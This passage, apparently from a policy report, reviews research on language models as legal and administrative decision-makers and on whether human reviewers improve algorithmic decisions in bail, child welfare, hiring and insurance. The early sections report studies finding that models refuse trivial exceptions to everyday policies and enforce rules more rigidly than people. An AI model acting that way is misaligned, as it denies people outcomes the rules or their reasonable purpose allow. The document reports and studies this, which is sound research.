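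Requiring the models to give reasons or supplying them with precedents had little effect on their decisions, although both affected people's. The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people. Posner and Saran had tried much the same approaches with GPT-4o without success.

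Katz found GPT-4o similarly rigid in contract disputes, according to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*. When the other party to a contract faced hardship, people sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as morally as well as legally right.

The pattern also appears outside law. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) tested people and language models on everyday policies, such as a price limit that a purchase exceeds by one cent. People were more willing to make an exception when the breach was trivial, while the models overwhelmingly refused. The paper proposes further training on examples of human judgement. If that works, the rigidity comes from how developers have trained these models so far, not from a fixed limit. An agency would still have to decide whose exceptions the model should copy, because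 copying the war-crimes judges would teach it to favour likeable defendants.

Models have trouble with unwritten exceptions, but they don't necessarily read rules mechanically. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) concludes that language models have some real competence with the concepts involved, and that their judgements about rule violations need not be worse for lacking a human touch. A more recent study of what a "reasonable person" would think or do, summarised in Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), found that chatbots performed well in some areas but showed worrying trends in others. If the benefit rules contain a hardship exception, a model that applies it is following the law, and nothing in Katz and Zamir's results suggests that a model would refuse to. Models face a harder case when the rules make no provision for funerals.

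Models also differ in what they treat as the right answer. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 decisions by five AI systems about whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable opportunity if they can fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time in the basic version of the test, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 per cent of cases. When an agency chooses a supplier, it may therefore also adopt a legal philosophy without knowing it.

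It is uncertain how far these findings apply to current models. Katz and Zamir's three models and GPT-5 all date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiments on later ones. In the car-accident study, newer models from the same companies followed the law more often, with OpenAI's rate rising from 50 to 100 per cent and Google's from 92 to 100. This suggests that greater ability can make a model follow rules more strictly, at least when the task has a definite legal answer.

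### Victims, prestige and good advocates

When the question is more open, language models do respond to facts that should not matter. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for the virtuous-victim effect, people's tendency to think better of someone's character because that person has been wronged. In one pair of stories, a student called Lucia lends a classmate her iPad. Lucia behaves the same way in both, but in only one does the classmate break the iPad. In earlier research, people rated the victim's moral character about half a point higher on a nine-point scale. The models rated it between 0.5 points (DeepSeek V3.1) and 1.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) higher.

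Liu also tested the halo effect, in which one impressive trait affects an unrelated judgement. Models awarded employees between about 1.6 and 3.1 times as much compensation for discrimination when the employer was a prestigious company. People awarded about three times as much, so most of the models were less biased than people on this measure. An expert witness's university made much less difference to the models than to human jurors.

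Liu ran each prompt only ten times per model and took the human figures from earlier experiments with different stories, so the comparisons with people are rough. The amounts also varied widely between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Katz and Zamir, by contrast, found much less variation among models' decisions than among people's. Models may be much more consistent when choosing between two outcomes than when naming an amount.

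A much larger study, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), found inconsistency and bias in sentencing across the 16 models it tested. The researchers started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one legally irrelevant detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. This gave them 177,100 versions of the facts. A fair model would give the same prison term after such a change. The bias was strongest on demographic details. Neither a model's size nor its release date made a significant difference, so the newer models' better scores on the car accident do not guarantee that they are fairer.

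In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models returned guilty verdicts less often than people did (21 per cent of cases versus 49 per cent), but both showed bias against White defendants. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) examined how models playing jurors respond to emotional appeals. Their early impressions persisted, and a statement from the defendant could help or hurt the defendant's case. The models did not deliberate as a group, and they read only text, so the study cannot show how they would react to a defendant's face or voice.

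These results seem to contradict the finding that sympathy for the war-crimes defendant did not affect GPT-4o's decision. The most likely explanation is that the questions were of different kinds. A precedent gave GPT-4o a legal reason to settle the appeal and set sympathy aside. No rule determines how moral Lucia is or exactly how many months a thief should serve, so irrelevant details have more room to influence the answer. Benefits work includes many questions of this second kind, such as whether a claimant is credible or took reasonable care over a form.

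Models also respond to how well someone argues. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. The researchers gave 20 judge set-ups the facts and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate. The judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and some were tested at more than one level of reasoning.

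Because each advocate appeared at random on either side, an advocate whose skill made no difference would win half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore measured a judge's persuadability as the distance from that half:

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of cases that each of two advocates won against the other, and $n$ is the number of cases they argued. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, $p_2$ is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won 58 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 to just over 90 per cent of cases. That figure was about 67 per cent when Gemini 3 Pro judged with its larger reasoning allowance, and just over 90 per cent when DeepSeek's chat model judged.

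A low score can also be a bad sign. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge that cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one will also let each advocate win about half the time, and their further tests suggest that some models have this problem. A good judge must be open to persuasion, or a hearing would be pointless. But in these experiments the better advocate was equally likely to be on either side, so skill was deciding cases with the same facts and law. In a benefits office, a claimant with a welfare adviser, or with better software to write her letter, could gain the same advantage over a claimant who writes her own.

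### What a reviewer would add

A human reviewer of a model's decisions could supply the flexibility that Katz and Zamir found missing, if the rules allow any discretion. The model's consistency may even help, because when it treats every funeral gift the same way, a caseworker's exception stands out and a supervisor can ask for the reason.

The same caseworker may also bring back an influence that the law excludes. The war-crimes judges were flexible, but they responded to the defendant's character, which had nothing to do with the appeal. Their written reasons would not have revealed this to a supervisor. Spamann and Klöhn could detect it only because they gave different judges different versions of one case, whereas an agency normally sees one version of each file. A model's reasons are no safer to rely on, since Posner doubts that they are what produced its decision.

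A human reviewer does not cancel a bias they share with the model. Both people and models rate victims more favourably, so a reviewer may see nothing odd in a recommendation that favours an appealing claimant over an equally deserving one. Some of the best evidence on how often reviewers improve on recommendations in practice comes from judges who override bail forecasts.

Katz and Zamir's finding also suggests a way to choose which cases a person should see. An agency could run each file through a model twice, once with an instruction to follow the law and once with one to do justice, and send the file to a caseworker when the two answers differ. The funeral case would probably qualify, even though the sum involved no uncertainty. None of these studies tested this design. The second answer would carry the biases that Liu and Hu found, and a well-written letter alone might trigger a review.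 Like simpler software, the design would miss any hardship that the file does not record.

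## Do people who override a machine improve its decisions?

Suppose a benefits agency's software refuses some claims, and a caseworker reviews each refusal before the letter goes out. She will reverse some wrong refusals, but also some correct ones, because she misreads a file or believes a story that isn't true. Whether her review helps depends on how often she does each, and on how the harm of refusing a valid claim compares with the harm of approving an invalid one.

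### The arithmetic of a review queue

Let $e$ be the share of refusals that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong refusals that the caseworker reverses, and $f$ the share of correct refusals that she reverses by mistake. Let $w$ be the harm of a wrongful refusal relative to the harm of a wrongful grant. If $w$ is 3, refusing someone who should get the benefit is three times as bad as paying someone who should not. For each refusal in the queue, her review prevents $w \cdot e \cdot d$ of harm on average and causes $(1-e) \cdot f$, so it reduces harm when

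$$w \cdot e \cdot d > (1-e) \cdot f$$

If 10 per cent of the 2,000 refusals are wrong, the queue contains 200 wrong refusals and 1,800 correct ones. A caseworker who catches 40 per cent of the wrong ones reverses 80 and leaves 120. If she also reverses 5 per cent of the correct ones, she wrongly grants 90 claims, and her review raises the total number of errors from 200 to 210.

Harm may still fall, because the review changes the kind of errors made. Eighty people now get money they would have gone without, and ninety get money they should not have. The review does more good than harm if $w$ is above 90/80, or 1.125. Most people would probably set $w$ higher than that for a means-tested benefit, since a claimant who is wrongly refused may miss her rent. A wrongful grant mainly costs the state money, although it can also hurt a claimant who later has to pay it back.

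The same caseworker does less good as the software improves, because she has fewer wrong refusals to catch and more correct ones to spoil:

| Share of refusals that are wrong | Errors before review | Errors after review | Review reduces harm if $w$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 600 | 430 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 200 | 210 | 1.13 |
| 5% | 100 | 155 | 2.38 |
| 2% | 40 | 122 | 6.13 |

A reviewer who reverses refusals at random reverses wrong and correct ones at the same rate, so $d$ equals $f$. If 10 per cent of refusals are wrong, her review reduces harm only if $w$ is above 9. But if wrongful refusals were that much worse, the agency would reduce harm further by granting all 2,000 claims without review. Review is therefore worth having only if the reviewer can tell wrong refusals from correct ones.

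The formula leaves out delay and staff time. It also requires knowing which refusals were wrong, including those that followed the rule but should be reversed on grounds of equity. Researchers who study real overrides seldom know this, and much of their work goes into estimating it.

### Sixty-two bail judges

The strongest evidence that overrides can make decisions worse comes from bail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant separately on the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone with the highest score for a new arrest, but judges could override it for any reason. The judges released 54 per cent of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12 per cent of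 those it recommended releasing.

A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested, even if she chooses well. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

$M_j$ is the rate of misconduct among the people judge $j$ released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is what the rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with those at lowest risk. If $M_j$ is higher than $M_{s(j)}$, the judge's overrides made her decisions less accurate.

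Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which in effect assigned judges to cases at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the researchers extrapolated from those judges' cases to the result of releasing everyone below it.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. In the journal version, they report the same split and find that the other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

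About 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. Among the people the judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested. The rate would have been an estimated 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everybody, which implies that the people they detained were, on average, lower risk than those they released.

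### What the better judges did differently

These comparisons count judges as better if their estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent, which makes the group broader than the 10 per cent who beat it. The better judges overrode the algorithm no less often than the others, and did not differ clearly from them in experience, sex, race, political affiliation or legal training. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

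Both groups treated the facts that the algorithm used, such as prior arrests, in almost the same way, but they differed over facts that it left out. The weaker judges were harsher towards defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They gave too little weight to warning signs that predicted misconduct, such as an officer's note that a defendant posed a threat to others.

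The two groups also set different conditions for release. The weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail. The better ones were about 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, such as treatment, and about 13 points more likely to order supervision. When the researchers surveyed 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and a defendant's finances, and less to race. A sympathetic judge might be quicker to notice a defendant's troubles in the first three areas, but the researchers did not ask about sympathy.

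The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing itself took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant. The study therefore can't show whether judges make better overrides when they talk to defendants. The law also allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a release out of mercy could count only as a good or bad prediction.

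### One judge in Wisconsin

The results of a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, were more favourable to human judgement. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a defendant without a deposit. In about half the cases, selected at random, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool that uses a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history.

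The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when the recommendation was hidden and about 25 per cent when it was shown. Showing it did not reduce the rate of wrong decisions, meaning cash bail for someone who would have behaved or a signature bond for someone who would not. If the tool had decided alone, it would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about who would miss court or commit a violent crime. A large language model would also have done worse than the judge.

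The two studies make different comparisons, which may explain why this looks like the opposite of Angelova's result. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in about 37 per cent of cases, while the judge working without it imposed cash bail in about 25 per cent. The tool's main fault was recommending cash bail for people who would have behaved without it. Some of its errors may therefore come from where the county drew the line between the two recommendations, rather than from ranking defendants badly. Angelova's method removes the difference in rates by holding the release rate constant.

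The Wisconsin error rate also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally harmful, which sets $w$ at 1. Someone who thought needless detention was worse would judge the tool even more severely. The trial involved only one judge, who might have resembled the better tenth of judges in the city Angelova studied.

Risk tools seem to make little difference in most courts. Dyevre (2026) reviews the research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

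### When the score was wrong

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see what reviewers do when the software is wrong. The county's child abuse hotline introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 in August 2016. The software labels a case a "mandatory" investigation if the predicted risk of the child's removal from home is 18 or higher, but a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves. After the launch, faulty database queries returned zeros for some facts about families, so workers saw the wrong scores.

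*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared families whose displayed scores were similar but whose correct scores differed. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of families whose correct score was higher, but about 30 per cent of the others. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the displayed score made little difference to how likely workers were to investigate.

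The later investigations support these choices. More than half of the investigated families with wrongly low scores in that range later received services, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in the range. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that investigators never see the score, so it can't have influenced their findings directly.

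Workers were less successful at ignoring scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all the families that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those that had the label only because of a database error.

The fault also made these mistakes unusually easy to find. The software had received zeros, but workers could look up the family's true history in the county's records and had heard the caller's account. They had also learned to screen calls without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this earlier experience might have helped, but a follow-up, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found no evidence that a worker's ability to compensate for the errors depended on experience.

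Workers agreed with the corrected score more often than with the faulty one, which shows that they could spot a number that did not fit the file. But the corrected score is still only a prediction, and spotting a faulty score is a more limited achievement than predicting harm better than a properly working model, which most of Angelova's judges failed to do.

Reviewers may also accept some errors more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research in Maryland on sentencing recommendations that contained human mistakes. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences, but to discount ones that were mistakenly high. In a benefits office, a reviewer who leans towards leniency could catch many wrongful refusals but let most wrongful grants through.

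### Two trials in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial involving 4,681 children whom callers had reported to the authorities in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. The researchers randomly chose which families' risk scores the teams could see. The teams did not have to use the scores, but they recorded them in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see them.

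Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure harm without relying on the agency's own judgements. They combined six kinds of visit, including injuries and confirmed maltreatment, into an index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see. This difference is small and barely statistically significant. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower for these children, but that difference was just short of statistical significance.

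The workers achieved this without following the scores, apparently by choosing better among families with similar scores. They investigated about 30 per cent of families whether or not they saw the scores, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they did. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 per cent when it had not. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes recorded uncertainty.

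The county had kept the caller's new allegation out of the software, which relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved the teams some searching through records, so that they could ask how the new allegation fitted the family's history. The teams' notes offer some support for this, because teams with access to the score more often mentioned siblings or custody and more often used words such as "new" and "prior".

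Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a score at a later stage. Over 14 months in Northampton County, they randomly varied whether supervisors saw a risk score alongside the records for 4,752 child referrals. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, with little change for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

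Both trials support giving people a score, but they mainly show that software can improve human decisions. They did not directly test whether people improve the software's decisions, because neither had a group in which the software decided alone.

### Would the software have done better alone?

Grimon and Mills tried to answer this indirectly, because the law did not allow the software to decide alone. They ranked the children whose scores the teams had not seen and imagined that the software had chosen the highest-scoring 30 per cent for investigation. Where the teams had made the same choice, the researchers already knew how the child fared.

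When a team had investigated a child the software would have passed over, the researchers assumed that the child would have done as well without a visit. This favours the software, since it treats those investigations as useless. When the software would have selected a child for investigation but the team had not investigated, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit would have helped.

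Teams with the score did better than this imaginary system, but the difference was within the margin of error when investigations were assumed to have realistic effects. The paper's abstract states more firmly that people and software together would outperform automation. The assumptions favour the software, so the true advantage may well be larger than the estimate, but the trial doesn't establish that.

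In a second comparison, Grimon and Mills looked at children with the top score of 20 whom the teams had decided not to investigate. These children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above it when they could. Workers who had seen the score and still declined to investigate were mostly right, so forcing them to investigate would have protected few additional children. However, the difference is not quite statistically significant.

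### Race, and reviewers' own biases

Studies of child welfare decisions in Allegheny County seem to disagree about whether racial disparities fall because of workers or because of the software. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared workers' decisions with those the software would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 per cent under the software, and workers reduced it to 9 per cent. Rittenhouse and colleagues instead examined how decisions changed when workers began to use the software. According to Grimon and Mills's summary of that work, racial disparities in the agency's interventions fell, but the effect on children's welfare was less clear.

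Both findings can be correct, because workers using the software may treat Black and white families more equally than either the software alone or workers without it. Grimon and Mills found this pattern in Colorado. Without the software's score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-risk Black child than another child at similar risk, and with it the gap largely disappeared. The software alone would have selected more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than the workers did.

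The Colorado figures on race are uncertain because the trial included only about 170 Black children. An earlier draft reported a highly statistically significant reduction in differences in harm between groups, but that significance came from a calculation error. In the corrected version, the reductions are large but could be due to chance.

A smaller racial gap also doesn't prove that decisions have improved, because the gap would shrink if workers stopped investigating Black children who were in danger. Grimon and Mills found no sign of more harm among low-scoring Black children, but had too few cases to rule it out. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* attributes the racial gap in Allegheny's investigations to other features of the cases, including how often the computer fault affected families of each race. Workers' attitudes may therefore explain less of the gap than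 one might infer from the raw figures.

In Kentucky, by contrast, overrides helped widen racial differences in bail detention after the state introduced a risk tool, according to a study by Alex Albright that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe. Judges overrode the tool more often for Black defendants at low or moderate risk than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed its recommendations more closely. Letting every judge override the tool can therefore increase inequality even when it gives similar defendants the same score.

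### Hiring and lending

Evidence from hiring also gives managers little reason to trust their instincts. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who frequently overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. The managers presumably believed they had seen something in a candidate that the test had missed.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would notice discrimination. Some received recommendations about candidates or borrowers from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

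In the formula's terms, these reviewers reversed wrong and correct recommendations at similar rates. Their choices showed less gender bias when the system was fair, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This suggests one reason for poor oversight is that a manager may notice that a recommendation is unfair and still see no reason to change it.

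### What a reviewer knows that the software does not

Reviewers seem to do best when they have a useful fact that the software lacks and know how much weight to give it. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, and the Allegheny workers had the family's true record. Most of the bail judges also had extra facts, but gave weight to the wrong ones, such as a missing telephone number.

Evidence from health care is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which doctors departed from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat, mostly without any measurable benefit to justify it. They also cite a study finding that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. None of these people were overriding an algorithm, but they were deciding whether a general rule fit a particular patient.

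None of the override studies described here took place in a benefits office, where reviewers may have an easier task. Bail judges and child protection workers have to predict what someone will do, and even a good prediction often turns out wrong. A benefits refusal more often depends on something that has already happened. The bereaved woman's caseworker can find out that the deposits paid for a funeral by ringing her and asking for the undertaker's invoice. That should raise $d$ without raising $f$ much, if the caseworker has time to make the call.

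### Which harm the researchers count

Whether overrides appear to improve decisions also depends on what researchers measure. Angelova and colleagues counted missed court dates and new arrests, but did not count a week in jail as a harm in each judge's score. They accounted for detention by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. This comparison isolates predictive accuracy, but it cannot show whether the release rate was right. In a separate analysis of social cost, they estimated that the city could have released about 1,950 more people a year without increasing the rate of misconduct.

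Child protection studies have a similar problem. When an investigator opens a case, it may mean that the worker was right to send someone, but it also depends on what the investigator counts as neglect. Later reports of maltreatment can fall because children are safer, or because neighbours and teachers have stopped calling. Baron and colleagues found a fall in such reports. Grimon and Mills found no clear change, even though hospital visits declined, and argue that reports are an unreliable measure because their quality varies with who makes them.

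Hospital records avoid much of that, but they miss harms that never bring a child to hospital and the effects of needless investigations on families. If investigations frighten children or make parents afraid to ask for help, a system that catches slightly more abuse could still do more harm overall. Accounting for this in the formula means choosing a different $w$, which is a moral judgement and can't be derived from the data.

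### Feeling in the evidence

These studies offer little direct evidence about emotional judgement because they seldom record what the reviewer felt. They record whether the reviewer departed from the software's advice and sometimes what happened next.

The closest thing to a test comes from Angelova's study of bail judges, which looked at what judges did after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, they became 5.4 percentage points less likely to release defendants who had nothing to do with that crime. Release rates had returned to normal by the fourth shift.

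Release rates fell mainly among the weaker judges, by 5.6 points, and hardly changed among the better judges. The drop mostly affected non-white defendants, whose chance of release fell by 10 points, compared with less than one point for white defendants. Yet misconduct among those released did not fall detectably, which suggests that the extra detentions did little to improve public safety.

Angelova and colleagues attribute this to the availability heuristic, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of something recent and vivid. Fear or indignation could produce the same pattern, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Either way, one shocking defendant affected how the judges treated others, much as one sick girl in Batson's experiment affected how the students treated the children ahead of her in the queue.

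Records of what reviewers say might help researchers study what reviewers feel. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues had verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing families, which could reveal worry or sympathy that is not visible in a final decision. But caseworkers may not say what they feel in front of a supervisor, or may express concern because they are expected to in their job. Grimon and Mills analysed written notes, and they counted words about family structure, timing and uncertainty, not distress.

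Compassion may lead a caseworker to ring the bereaved woman and discover a wrongful refusal, which raises $d$. It may also lead her to believe a touching story from someone who has no right to the money, which raises $f$. To find out which effect is larger, a study would have to measure caseworkers' compassion and then check whether both kinds of claim were valid.

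## Why does human review become rubber-stamping?

Rubber-stamping means approving automated output without independently examining the case. A caseworker who does this can't catch a wrongful refusal. One of the best-documented examples of rubber-stamping comes from health insurance.

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's review doctors had signed the denial letter. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that the same doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

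Cigna's system, PXDX, compares each test or treatment with a list of those the company accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't on the list, the system sends the claim to a doctor to refuse. Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said signing fifty took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

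Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them but declined to give details. According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members later sued the company in California, alleging that it failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly.

### When agreement is justified

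A reviewer who almost never overrides the software may be working with good software. Suppose a caseworker reverses 40 of 2,000 refusals. If 40 were wrong and she found them all, her review was perfect. If 200 were wrong, she missed at least 160. If she chose 40 files at random, she contributed nothing. Her override rate is 2 per cent in all three situations.

A high override rate is no more informative than a low one. In Angelova's study, bail judges released more than half of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and most of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

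A reviewer who approves a decision without examining the case is rubber-stamping, even if the decision is right. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if ProPublica's figure is correct, Cigna's doctors were rubber-stamping. The figure does not show how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, said it identified claims that the company had a right to refuse.

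Appeals give only a rough idea of the error rate. In a different Cigna programme, which approves procedures in advance for older patients, members appealed about one refusal in five and won about 80 per cent of those appeals, according to a congressional inquiry reported by ProPublica. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals may be much lower than 80 per cent.

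To measure how much a recommendation influences reviewers, researchers need to know what the reviewers would have decided without it. In the Wisconsin bail trial, which made this comparison possible, seeing the risk tool's recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it only from about 70 to 75 per cent, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

### The price of opening a file

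Some reviewers don't examine cases because their employer has not paid for the time. Muney told ProPublica that making doctors review each refusal would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and then a doctor reading the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small bills than to refuse them.

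PXDX made it worthwhile to refuse small claims because nobody had to open the file. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Properly reviewing each claim could have cost more than it saved. Cigna added the test, and it also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

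A benefits office could create the same pressure without meaning to. A caseworker who spends ten minutes on each of 2,000 refusals needs about nine working weeks. If her manager allows her one week, she has 67 seconds per file, which is not enough time to phone a claimant.

Reviewers who are short of time also have to choose which people to neglect, and the software's scores make that choice easy. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes employers who use automated tools to score job applicants. The employers generally required hiring managers to review the scores and choose candidates themselves. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring applicants.

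In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each job applicant red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green applicants, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red applicants' rejections as fully automated, even though a person clicked the button. Two applicants for the same job can therefore get different kinds of decision, and the one the tool rated lower is more likely to be rejected without meaningful human review.

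This habit also makes the software's mistakes harder to correct. A manager who interviews a poor candidate marked green learns that the software can rate people too highly. But she never meets the good candidates marked red, so the software's rejections look more reliable to her than they are.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) traces the research to aircraft cockpits, where crews relied on automated cues instead of checking things themselves.

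The bias produces omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the software's wrong advice. A caseworker makes an omission error if she never opens the bereaved woman's file because no alert appeared. She makes a commission error if she opens the file, sees the undertaker's invoice and still approves the refusal because the software recommends it.

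Kazim and Tomlinson cite a 2012 review of 74 papers which concluded that automation bias was fairly robust across fields. Some later research they describe found that people rely more on automation when several tasks compete for their attention or when the output is hard to check, and may do so even if they don't much trust it. Too little work can have the same effect, because people stop putting in effort.

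The evidence from public administration is less clear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three studies in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, who played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each participant saw a numerical prediction of the teachers' performance and was led to believe that either an algorithm or a person had produced it. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a person's, and in the third study, which used civil servants, they were less likely to. That study took place soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits.

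These studies tested whether people prefer a machine's advice to a person's. Participants could still have relied too heavily on the number they were given, whether it came from a machine or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also suggest that their participants, unlike pilots, had little experience of reliable automation, so officials might defer more as they get used to it.

The second study did find that participants deferred selectively. They were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name. Researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow a prediction more readily when it matches a stereotype they already hold. An agency that looked only at the average rate of agreement would miss this pattern.

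### Errors too rare to look for

People have less reason to stay attentive as an AI system improves, according to a formal model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Past some point, a firm may get worse decisions by pairing its staff with a very good algorithm than with a mediocre one. Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs. Those who received the better algorithm's advice judged the applicants less accurately than those who received the worse one's.

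The incentive problem is easy to express in the terms of the review queue, where $e$ is the share of refusals that are wrong and $d$ the share of those that the caseworker catches. Let $c$ be the effort of checking one file, and $B$ whatever she gains from catching an error, such as a bonus or the satisfaction of helping someone. Checking is worth the effort to her only if

$$e \cdot d \cdot B > c$$

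If 10 per cent of refusals are wrong and she catches 40 per cent of them, $B$ must be more than 25 times $c$. If the software improves until only 2 per cent are wrong, $B$ must be more than 125 times $c$. In research summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon similarly conclude that motivating people to oversee modern AI tools becomes more expensive as the tools improve, because the tools fail rarely and unpredictably.

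A survey of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Humanwashing*, fits this pattern. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Together they did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than people, but working together helped where it was not. Inattention could explain the losses, but so could reviewers overriding good advice too often, as the bail judges did.

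### Seeing the answer first

A reviewer usually sees the software's recommendation before forming her own view. According to *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people given wrong advice by an AI system make worse decisions on average than they would have made with no advice.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that showing people the recommendation later, or otherwise making them think about the case, significantly reduces overreliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation at the start. But users like these methods less, and some of the methods take longer, so an office with a backlog has reason to avoid them.

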